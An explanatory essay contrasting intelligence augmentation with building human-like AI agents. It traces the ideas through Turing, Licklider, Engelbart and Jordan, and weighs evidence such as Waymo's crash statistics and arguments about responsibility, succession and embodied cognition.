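# Augmenting human intelligence or building human-like artificial agents

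## What is the difference between augmenting people and building human-like agents?

Intelligence augmentation means using machines to make people better at thinking, deciding and acting, while people remain the ones who act. Building human-like agents means making artificial systems that do what a person does, pursuing goals over many steps without a person directing each one. A spreadsheet augments an accountant, whereas a driverless taxi does a driver's job. Engineers have pursued both aims since the early decades of the electronic computer. Much of today's technology could serve either, so the difference is often harder to see than in these examples. The two aims differ in what people build, who acts once it is built, and how people judge whether it works.

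### One model, two deployments

Imagine a city office that hears appeals from people it has refused housing benefit. The office buys access to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to instructions. In the first year, a caseworker reads each file, asks the model which regulations apply, decides the appeal, and has the model draft a letter, which she corrects and signs. In the second year, the office connects the same model to its case database, mail system and payments software, and adds a short program that keeps calling the model until the case closes. When an appeal arrives, the model fetches the records, writes to the claimant for a missing payslip, picks an outcome, sends the letter and releases the money.

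The office did not retrain the model between the two years, but it changed the software around it. In the first year, its engineers built an editing window and a quick way to look up a cited regulation. In the second, they built permissions, a control loop and a log. The caseworker used to decide, and a claimant could ring her and ask why. Now a person gets involved only after the decision, if at all. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its own steps without human direction, and these changes took the system from almost no autonomy to almost complete autonomy.

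Both years involved some automation, in which a machine took over a task from a person. The drafting aid took over typing and part of the looking-up, and the agent took over the appeal. Augmentation can therefore include automation, and a tool that took no work off its user would be of little use. The dispute between the programmes is about which tasks go to the machine and whether the person keeps the task that the others serve.

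The aid and the agent are also tested differently. To test the drafting aid, the office has to compare the caseworker's decisions with the aid to her decisions without it. The difference is called the assistance gain. Testing an AI by how well people perform with it, instead of how it performs alone, is called team evaluation (some researchers say centaur evaluation, after the chess players who competed together with a computer). To test the agent, the office counts the appeals it closes correctly without help. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that errs in a fifth of all cases is unfit to run alone, but it may be a good aid if a caseworker can quickly spot its errors. Another model may rarely err but give reasons nobody can check, in which case the caseworker gains little from using it.

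Training matters as well as deployment. Developers can reward a model for finishing long tasks unattended, or for asking when an instruction is unclear, and the resulting model will suit one of the two offices better. Still, a description of the model alone is seldom enough to identify which programme it belongs to.

### What "human-like" can mean

People call machines "human-like" in three senses, and a system can fit one without fitting the others. It may work by the same mechanisms as a human. For example, a psychologist's simulation of memory should forget what people forget, and for the same reasons. It may behave as a person does, regardless of its internal mechanisms. Or it may fill a person's role, doing the work a person would otherwise do.

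The agent in the benefits office fills a caseworker's role, but it need not resemble a caseworker in any other way. It can read a long file in seconds and handle a hundred appeals at once, and its letters may be too stiff to pass for a person's. The drafting aid fills nobody's role, yet it may behave more like a human than the agent does, chatting with the caseworker in a friendly first person. Role is the sense of "human-like" that matters for the choice between the programmes, because a system that fills a person's role leaves that person with different work or none. People often confuse these senses, for example by concluding that a system can't do people's jobs because it doesn't reason as they do.

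### Turing's game and the Dartmouth proposal

The English mathematician Alan Turing chose to compare machines with people by their behaviour. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to answer, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

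Players in Turing's game typed their messages, which hid their voices and appearance. Turing considered this a merit because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. Those who hold that thinking is embodied, meaning that it depends on having a body that perceives, moves and has needs, doubt that anyone can draw such a line. Turing also raised what he called a very strong objection to his own test, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. Success in the game is therefore a sign of intelligence, but a machine that fails might still be intelligent.

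One of Turing's sample exchanges shows how different the two programmes' standards are. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is too low by 100. A slow and slightly wrong sum is a good move in the imitation game, because people are slow at sums and make mistakes, but it would be a defect in an accountant's adding machine. The game has no role for a person whom the machine helps, since the human players are a rival and a judge.

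The role sense appears briefly in the same paper. Turing explained the digital computer as a machine for carrying out whatever a "human computer" could do, meaning a person whose job was to calculate with paper and a rule book and who had no authority to depart from the rules.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study at Dartmouth College, in a proposal that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. For their purposes, they took the problem to be making a machine behave in ways that we would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves, and solve kinds of problems that only people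 could then solve. They used human performance as the measure throughout, and their list of topics did not include the person who might use such a machine.

### Ashby's amplifier

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he argued that solving a problem, such as a puzzle or an intelligence test question, means selecting the right answer from a set of candidates. Intellectual power may therefore be nothing more than the power of appropriate selection. Since engineers know how to amplify a power of selection, he reasoned, they can also amplify intellectual power, much as an engine amplifies the strength of the person operating it.

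Ashby's argument depends heavily on the premise that intelligence is selection, which he offered only as a possibility. The premise explains little about where the candidates for selection come from, which is often the difficult part in a real case. The argument also doesn't specify whose intelligence grows. Ashby's illustration was a talking box that gives correct answers to difficult questions, and his precedent was the genes, which build a brain that surpasses anything they could have specified in detail. Both examples could equally well describe a machine that outgrows its designer. People who later treated "intelligence amplification" as the opposite of artificial intelligence read into Ashby a contrast that his argument doesn't need.

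### Licklider's working day

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) gave people a definite role alongside computers. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, and neither species can survive without the other. He wrote that no such partnership between people and computers existed yet. There were tools that extended an operator's arm or eye and, increasingly, automated systems in which the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate.

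Suppose that in the second year the benefits office keeps the caseworker on to click "approve" under two hundred of the agent's decisions a day. She still decides according to the organisation chart, but by Licklider's standard she has become a component that was too awkward to remove, and having a person at the end of the process is not enough to make it augmentation.

Licklider based his case for partnership on a record of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, having found no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, he tried to note what he did during the hours he regarded as working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but saw the relations immediately when the graphs were finished. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how the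 intelligibility of speech depends on the ratio of speech to noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio in the same way. After spending several hours converting the data, he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He was most embarrassed to find that clerical feasibility, more than intellectual capability, had governed his choice of what to attempt.

The figure of 85 per cent is weak evidence because it comes from one subject, who was also the observer and the author. He admitted that the sampling was inadequate and that keeping records soon became the main thing he did. The figure deserves no weight as a measurement of scientists in general, but the reasoning is stronger. If preparation limits thought, and machines do the preparation better, then a machine that can't think may still improve a person's thinking a good deal.

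Licklider derived a division of labour from this. People would set the goals, pose the questions, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria, judge the results and handle the very improbable situations that programs did not cover. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. They would also do some diagnosis and some recognising of what is relevant, but with "a clearly secondary status". Part of this division is out of date, because current language models can suggest hypotheses and recall relevant work published decades ago, both of which Licklider reserved for people. Keeping goal-setting and the judging of results for people has held up better, because those tasks determine who is in charge, while most of the others were assigned to people because the machines of 1960 could not do them.

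He also wanted computers to accept goals as instructions. People tell a computer each step and its order, he observed, but they tell one another what they want to achieve. Nobody sets out from Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. Real-time cooperation would need machines that find the steps themselves, or at least ready-made routines that a person can call up by name. Taking "resolve this appeal" as an instruction is the ability that turns the benefits office's model into an agent, and a founder of augmentation wanted that ability so that the person could give directions more easily.

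Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and noted that a program already proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar errors. To avoid arguing with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and argued for symbiosis only in the years before then. A study group advising the Air Force had estimated that machines alone would do little military thinking before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, and those years should be the most creative in history. The group's date was far too early, but the date matters less than the form of the argument. Anyone who defends augmentation only on the ground that people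 still do some things better has, like Licklider, a defense that holds only as long as that remains true.

### Engelbart's trained human

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, set no such time limit on the programme. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and find solutions. Engelbart had in mind diplomats, lawyers and biologists, and problems lasting anywhere from twenty minutes to twenty years. His opening example is an architect working at a screen about three feet across with a computer he calls a "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, enters the thickness of the walls and looks at the house from the road. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the roadway between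 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

Engelbart's lasting contribution was to treat a trained person, together with their language, artefacts and methodology, as the unit to improve. He coined the term "H-LAM/T system" for this unit, in which a computer is one artefact. He argued that people already owe most of their effectiveness to what their culture has given them, which he sorted into artefacts, language, methods of work, and the training needed to use the other three. He thought native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited a given person's effectiveness, which left a great deal of room for better tools and methods.

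To show that tools matter, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. According to *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), copying the sentence *Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization* took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 in ordinary handwriting and 42 with the brick, even in the large letters that a hurried writer had to use. Writing it twice with the brick tired the hand and arm. Engelbart suggested that if a civilisation's handiest pencil had been that clumsy, people would have kept fewer records, commerce and government would have developed differently, and fewer people would have bothered to write out a long argument or play with a new idea.

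The experiment shows only that writing with a brick is slow. Its implications for civilisation are conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only that it gave a little intuitive support to his hypothesis that how people handle symbols outside their heads affects both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. But it does show that a tool can do more than speed up what its user would have done anyway, because changing how someone does basic tasks changes which more complex tasks are worth attempting. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, roughly as a word processor does now. He expected its owner to write a first draft in any order, rearrange it quickly and, in time, develop more complicated lines of thought than the old machine would have made practical. By the same reasoning, an office that gives its caseworker a language model without changing her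 training or procedures has changed only one part of a system and should expect a fraction of the benefit.

*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter version of the framework, gives an example close to the benefits office. Writing a memorandum involves planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing the copy and distributing it. The writer does some of these steps in his head and others with tools. The executive capability, as Engelbart called it, sits above these steps and consists of choosing which to take, in what order, and supervising the result. With the drafting aid, the machine did most of the composing and the caseworker kept the executive capability, whereas the agent both composes and has the executive capability.

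Engelbart's colleagues joked that they were after an "intelligence amplifier". He disliked the term, which was Ashby's, because he didn't aim to raise anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it on the condition, set out in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, language, tools and methods. In this sense, he wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries. The Computer History Museum describes the difference between his aim and that of the AI researchers of his day as an early fork in the road. That is a fair account of the goals, but Licklider and Engelbart saw more common ground than the image suggests. Licklider conceded that the AI researchers would eventually reach their goal, and Engelbart thought he was building a kind of artificial intelligence himself.

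### Jordan's third category

In *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018), Michael Jordan, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, complained that public discussion of "AI" conflated several projects, and he distinguished three. Human-imitative AI is the Dartmouth ambition of building machines with human-like intelligence. Intelligence augmentation uses computation and data to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure is a network of computation, data and physical things that makes people's surroundings safer and more useful to them.

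Jordan explained the need for a third category with a story about his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound scan showed white spots around the heart of the foetus, and a geneticist told the couple that these were markers for Down's syndrome and put the risk at one in twenty. A test to confirm the diagnosis carried a risk of roughly one in three hundred of killing the foetus. Jordan found that the figures came from a British study done about ten years before, on a machine with a lower resolution than the hospital's. The newer machine showed more white spots, and many were probably noise. When Jordan told the geneticist, she recalled that diagnoses had gone up a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy.

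A cleverer geneticist, human or artificial, might have caught the mistake, but the obvious remedy is the system the hospital lacked, one that tracks where a statistic came from and whether it still applies to the machine in use. [Jordan] argued more broadly that success in imitating people is neither sufficient nor necessary for building such systems. He expected a good network of self-driving cars to look more like air-traffic control, with vehicles exchanging data, than like today's roads with an artificial driver behind each wheel.

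The boundaries of his scheme are loose, since a search engine is infrastructure as well as an aid to memory, and an agent may run on top of either. But the scheme adds an option that a choice between aid and agent leaves out, which is to improve the infrastructure. Some appeals in the benefits office arise only because a claimant's wage records arrived late or in the wrong format. Repairing the exchange of records between employers and the city would prevent the refusals that lead to these appeals, so neither a caseworker nor an agent would need to decide them.

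## What does each programme aim for, and what does it value?

Both programmes claim to serve people, but they disagree about what people lose when a machine does a job well without them. Supporters of human-like agents tend to start from people like the claimant who has waited eight months for the benefits office to hear her appeal. She may not care who decides it, as long as the decision is quick and correct. Supporters of augmentation tend to start from people like the claimant whom the office has already refused twice. He may want above all to put his case to a person who will be held responsible for a wrong decision.

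### The case for handing over the whole job

Some work injures the people who do it, and some is so boring that they do it only for the wage. Better tools still leave a person in the minefield or in front of ten thousand near-identical invoices. Dullness is a better reason for autonomy than danger alone, because a remote-controlled robot also gets its operator out of the minefield, but someone still has to steer it all day.

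Aids also depend on having someone to use them. A tool that makes doctors better does little for a village without a doctor, and software for interpreters doesn't help a hospital at night if no interpreter is on shift. In such places the alternative to an agent is nobody at all, and even a mediocre agent may be better than that. This argument for agents is much weaker where an employer created the shortage by cutting staff.

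The argument from abundance is that agents can raise output further than aids can. An aid that doubles each worker's output only doubles total output, because the number of workers stays the same, whereas a firm can run as many copies of an agent as its computing budget allows. Mechanize, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, takes this argument furthest. Its founders expect the automation of all labour to bring much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. This would require agents to do nearly everything, because any essential task that only people could do would limit output. Who receives the extra output would still depend on wages and bargaining power.

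### Driverless cars

Driving offers the best measurements of what happens when a machine replaces a person. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than average drivers would have had over that distance (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. The second figure is based on few crashes. Calculated from the published numbers, there were about 3, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

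The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, checked Waymo's record independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 per cent of 736. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For crashes with injuries, the institute found a reduction of 81 per cent, close to the company's own figure. Both comparisons depend on mileage,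 which only Waymo publishes, so the evidence doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are.

Some of the advantage could come from empty seats, since a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that, among crashes above a severity threshold, 66 per cent of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28 per cent for driverless cars and 44 per cent for driverless cars with a passenger aboard. Empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. That 42 per cent shouldn't be taken off Waymo's reduction, because it concerns how often a crash hurts someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo can also reasonably reply that airbags fire in empty cars too, and that crashes in which an airbag fired fell by the same 82 per cent.

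The comparison also depends on which roads and drivers are in the benchmark. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the insurers' study happened on streets with a speed limit below 25 miles per hour, against 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That makes it the right benchmark for judging whether a city would have fewer injuries if robotaxis replaced its present drivers, but beating it doesn't establish that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person.

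A defender of augmentation would rather compare driverless cars with people whose cars brake automatically in an emergency. Waymo cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re that comes close to this comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, which typically have better safety features. If those figures hold up, for every 100 claims among drivers overall, people in the newer cars had about 80 and Waymo had 8, so the newer cars closed roughly a fifth of the gap between drivers overall and Waymo. Partial automation may also bring new dangers. IIHS warns that people who supervise a car that steers itself pay less attention and trust it too much.

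Cars that crash less per mile do not guarantee fewer injuries across a city. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. (The article calls this a rise of 2.6 per cent, but it is 0.4 per cent.) City totals are a poor test, because people in the insurers' study areas drove over four thousand times as far as Waymo's cars did. The article's better objection is that robotaxis may draw passengers from buses and trains and so add to traffic. Waymo answers that its service would have to raise total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes, but the arithmetic is wrong. At 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 Waymo miles carry the risk of about 18 ordinary ones. Assuming that buses and trains add almost no risk, injuries fall if more than about 18 of those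 100 miles replace miles that somebody would otherwise have driven, and rise if fewer do. Streetsblog reports that Waymo offered no proof that it gets people out of their own cars.

Events in November 2026 exposed faults that the injury figures don't capture. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into active construction zones, and that the company stopped freeway driving across the country. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. The federal regulator was also asking whether a software update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that schools in Austin had documented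 19 violations. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Replacing the driver moves responsibility to a company, which can repeat or correct an error across its whole fleet. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus is personally at fault, whereas the regulator's inquiry into Waymo for the same behaviour covers 2,895 vehicles.

On surface streets, there is strong evidence that replacing the average driver with an automated system reduces injuries. It is reasonable to infer that it also reduces deaths, but nobody has yet measured this. Driving is an unusually good case for replacement because passengers and pedestrians mostly want the same thing, for everyone to arrive unhurt, and failures are easy to count. People disagree much more about what makes a good decision on a housing appeal.

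### Copying people to understand them

Other researchers want human-like machines because they want to understand people. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from "human-like" performance, which also means making similar mistakes, being unsure in the same places and disagreeing as much as people do. The slow, wrong sum in Turing's game counts as a success by the human-like standard.

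They also found that common tests are bad at detecting it. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks for skills such as moral judgement and recognising irony, and put them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answer in 69.7 per cent of trials. When asked to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed in only 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A machine with a perfect score on that test would be quite unlike the people who took it. This scientific aim conflicts least with augmentation, since a psychologist can learn from a model of memory without using it to replace a worker.

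Engineers may also copy people because it is a practical way to train a machine. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) wanted agents that could follow and give spoken-style instructions in a simulated playroom. The group couldn't write a rule for what makes an agent useful, so they considered letting human judges reward good behaviour. But if an agent at first succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, a judge has to watch about a thousand attempts to find one to reward. The group instead recorded 610,608 short episodes in which one person set a task and another carried it out, and trained agents to imitate them. Human judgement could then be used to improve agents that were already fairly competent. Engelbart could have endorsed part of the group's stated aim, which was to build agents that usefully assist people.

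### Welcome successors

A few writers are attracted to building human-like agents partly because the machines could outgrow people. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit its culture but not its genes. He thought people could hope that these machines would surpass them, as parents generally hope their children will.

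Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), gave a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* and argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity and could halt the research, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should prepare for succession without fear.

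The last step is doubtful even among people, since the cleverest rarely hold the most power. Even if all four steps were sound, they would support only a prediction. Welcoming succession also requires believing that the machines would carry on what is valuable about humanity. Someone who thinks this is knowledge may be satisfied, but anyone who instead values people's lives and attachments will see a world without them as a loss, however much its machines know. It is possible to want driverless taxis without welcoming succession, and most people who want them do not welcome it.

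### The case for keeping people in charge

Terry Winograd worked in both programmes. Around 1970 he wrote SHRDLU, a well-known program that obeyed typed instructions about toy blocks, and he later taught human-computer interaction at Stanford. In *Shifting Viewpoints* (2006) he contrasted a "rationalistic" approach, which treats people as thinking machines whose workings engineers can reproduce, with a "design" approach, which studies how people interact with their surroundings. A designer in this sense can succeed without a theory of intelligence, by finding out what people are trying to do and whether the system lets them do it. A program that usually identifies what its user wants is still badly designed if she can't correct its mistakes.

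Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman also objects to calling software a teammate. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes the worry about treating AI as a teammate as a loss of human oversight and control, and accepts human-AI collaboration only if people keep the leading role and final authority.

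The word "teammate" matters because teammates share blame. A refused claimant needs someone who can explain the refusal, reverse it and face consequences for carelessness, and a language model can't face consequences. But a caseworker who approves two hundred decisions a day is responsible in name only, because she is there to take the blame for errors she had no time to find. Responsibility is a reason for augmentation only if she has the time, information and power to overrule the machine.

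Agency is a separate value, because a system may complete a task and still override the person it serves. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an older person who misses a dose of medicine. An agent can send another reminder and a robot can fetch the pill, but neither would find out by doing so whether the person forgot, feels ill from the drug or has decided not to take it. They want developers to judge such systems by what people can understand, decide and do over time, as well as by whether the task got done. They accept handing over routine, low-risk, reversible tasks almost completely. However, their own proposal would track a person's body, behaviour and emotions through sensors and a long-term memory, and some people would feel less free under such attention, even with the consent and right of correction that they require.

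Ding and colleagues also worry about the power of the relatively few institutions that build general-purpose models and decide what values the models follow. If people come to contribute less to production and knowledge, those institutions will gain authority over both society's goals and its acceptable values. Augmentation keeps more people involved, but an aid that everyone rents from the same few companies spreads those companies' values just as widely. To spread power, users would also need some control over the tool.

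The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note from its offices for doctrine and for culture and education, offers a defence that does not depend on people outperforming machines. Unlike Licklider's, it still holds when machines improve. It describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body and lives in relationships, and treats AI as a product of that intelligence rather than another form of it. In the note, a person's dignity does not depend on skill or achievement. This view is based on the belief that God created human beings in his image, but a secular reader can also hold that people's worth is independent of their output. By the same reasoning, a machine that does someone's job better does not diminish their dignity. The stronger objection to replacement concerns work in which the relationship is part of the benefit, such as sitting with a dying patient.

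Meaningful work is the part of the case that varies most in strength from job to job. A caseworker may value her skill, her colleagues and the knowledge that claimants need her, but few people would miss checking invoices if they kept the income. Sensible people disagree about whether leisure, family or voluntary work could replace what a good job provides, and the answer depends on values as well as evidence.

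The aims differ enough that success at one can count for little at another:

| | Augmenting a person | Doing a person's job | Modelling the mind | Succeeding humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People who think, decide and act better | Finished work without a worker | An explanation of human thought | Descendants more capable than people |
| Measure of success | What people achieve with the machine, and can still do without it | Quality, cost and safety of the machine's work | The same errors, doubts and disagreements as people | Knowledge and capability that outlast humanity |
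| View of the person | The one who acts | The customer, or the worker it replaces | The thing to explain | An ancestor |
| Bearer of responsibility | The user, with the maker answerable for defects | The company that runs the machine | The researcher | Eventually the machines themselves |

### What organisations say and what they sell

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that this definition contains a value judgement, because it makes paid work the measure and ranks other work below it. The charter also promises that AGI will benefit everyone and that OpenAI will avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. ChatGPT, the company's best-known product, is more of an aid than the definition suggests.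 *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists from OpenAI and Harvard, found that about half of the messages it classified asked for information or advice. Since 2025 OpenAI has also sold agents that operate a web browser or write software with little supervision, a step towards the autonomous systems that the charter describes.

Of these programmes, Mechanize's work most closely matches its stated aim. It announced in 2025 that it wanted to enable the full automation of the economy, and it builds simulated workplaces where AI developers can train and test agents. However, it began with software engineering, a very small part of the economy.

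In his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a plan to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". Meta's assistant and its camera-equipped glasses fit the promise fairly well. But in June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta intended to let advertisers fully automate creating and targeting advertisements by the end of 2026, which would replace work that agency staff do. Meta also depends on advertising revenue, so its personal assistant has to serve advertisers as well as the user.

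Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI research at Microsoft, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and always works in the service of people. Three months later he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months. The two statements are compatible only if "humanist" means that people control the AI and share in its benefits, not that they go on doing the work. The name of Microsoft's main AI product, Copilot, suggests that people will still do the work with AI's help.

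Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In its launch statement, the lab criticised an exclusive focus on fully autonomous systems and promised AI that works with people. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets researchers and developers retrain openly available models for their own purposes. This gives more people power over how models behave, which is one of augmentation's aims. But customers can use Tinker to train models that replace people as easily as models that assist them, so the product is compatible with the lab's promise but does little to ensure it is kept.

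### Whose task, and what kind of likeness?

Workers often want some of their own tasks automated. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about tasks in their jobs, and respondents favoured automation for about 46 per cent of the tasks. The most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. A worker who automates some tasks to do the rest better is using automation for augmentation, provided that she chooses which tasks to automate and keeps her job.

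A single machine can also replace one person and extend another's abilities. A driverless taxi takes a driver's job and lets a blind passenger travel alone. Calling it "augmentation" or "replacement" without saying for whom leaves out its effect on the other person, and sellers usually name the person who gains.

Developers can give almost any system a human-like manner, which confuses matters further. In the 1960s, some users confided in Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA as if it understood them, although it was a simple program that turned their typed statements back into questions. In an editors' note in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on machines that infer what people believe and want, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) suggest that "perhaps" human-like social intelligence should not be AI's ultimate goal. They think giving up that goal may reduce people's tendency to treat systems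 as persons, as far as that is possible with machines that produce human language, and may spare people some harm. They report no experiment to support this argument, and they also credit human biases with fostering trust and making other people's actions easier to predict.

Ying and colleagues argue instead that a machine that reasons in human ways should be easier to work with, because people already know how to predict other people. This benefit depends on how the machine reasons. A warm voice and a first name only make it seem human, and if it reasons differently, they encourage users to predict it wrongly. In August 2025, Suleyman argued that developers should build AI for people, not to be a person. Two months later, Microsoft gave Copilot an animated face called Mico.

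## Do bodies and social life make human intelligence hard to copy?

Some defenders of augmentation argue from the nature of human intelligence, and not only from the harm that replacement might do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence depends on having a body and living in a society.
2. Artificial agents have neither, or have them only in part.
3. Agents will therefore fall short of people wherever the work draws on a body or a society.
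4. So machines do better to extend people than to copy them.

The argument that a machine needs a body because people think with theirs also assumes that a machine can't get the same results in another way. Its supporters often leave this assumption out. People drive with two eyes, trained reflexes and a fear of getting hurt, while Waymo cars have laser sensors and no fear, and injure fewer people per mile on surface streets than human drivers do.

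### Where the premises come from

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the artificial intelligence of his day, which applied explicit rules to explicit facts. He objected that someone crossing a crowded room doesn't search a list of facts for the relevant ones, because her body, needs and habits already make some things stand out. He argued that a programmer who tries to write rules for what is relevant needs further rules for when those apply, and so on without end. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart contrasted learner drivers, who change gear at a speed the instructor has named, with experienced drivers, who change by feel and often can't state a rule. Dreyfus did not rule out intelligent machines. *Is Logic in the Mind or in the World?* (2012) cites his 2007 call to make AI "more Heideggerian", after the philosopher Martin Heidegger,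 who held that people understand things first by using them.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a computer help system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she compared how much two first-time users could see and hear of each other with how much the machine could detect, which was little more than button presses and opening doors. Its designers had given it a plan for each copying job. When users strayed from the plan without triggering a sensor, the machine kept giving instructions for a job they were no longer doing. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource but work out their actual steps in the situation, just as a canoeist who has planned a route through rapids still responds to the current.

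For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins watched a navigation team on a US Navy ship. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings down, and another drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. Nobody did the whole calculation, and the chart and instruments did part of it. When the gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the crew had to make extra corrections by hand and settled into a workable division of labour that nobody had designed.

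In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories copied a new kind of gas laser, and found none that had built a working one from published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already knew how. In *Artificial Experts* (1990) he argued that people acquire such knowledge by socialisation, and that machines often appear to share it only because users correct the machines' mistakes without noticing.

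All four studies support the idea that human thinking is embodied or socially embedded. Socially embedded thinking depends on relationships, shared practices, institutions and being answerable to others. But Collins's later work weakens the case for the body. He spent years among physicists who look for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of them answered the same technical questions. Nine other physicists read the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven couldn't tell who was the physicist, and two thought it was Collins. He had never done their experiments, so he must have learned to talk as they do mostly by talking with them. However, he already had a body and a human upbringing, which a language model lacks.

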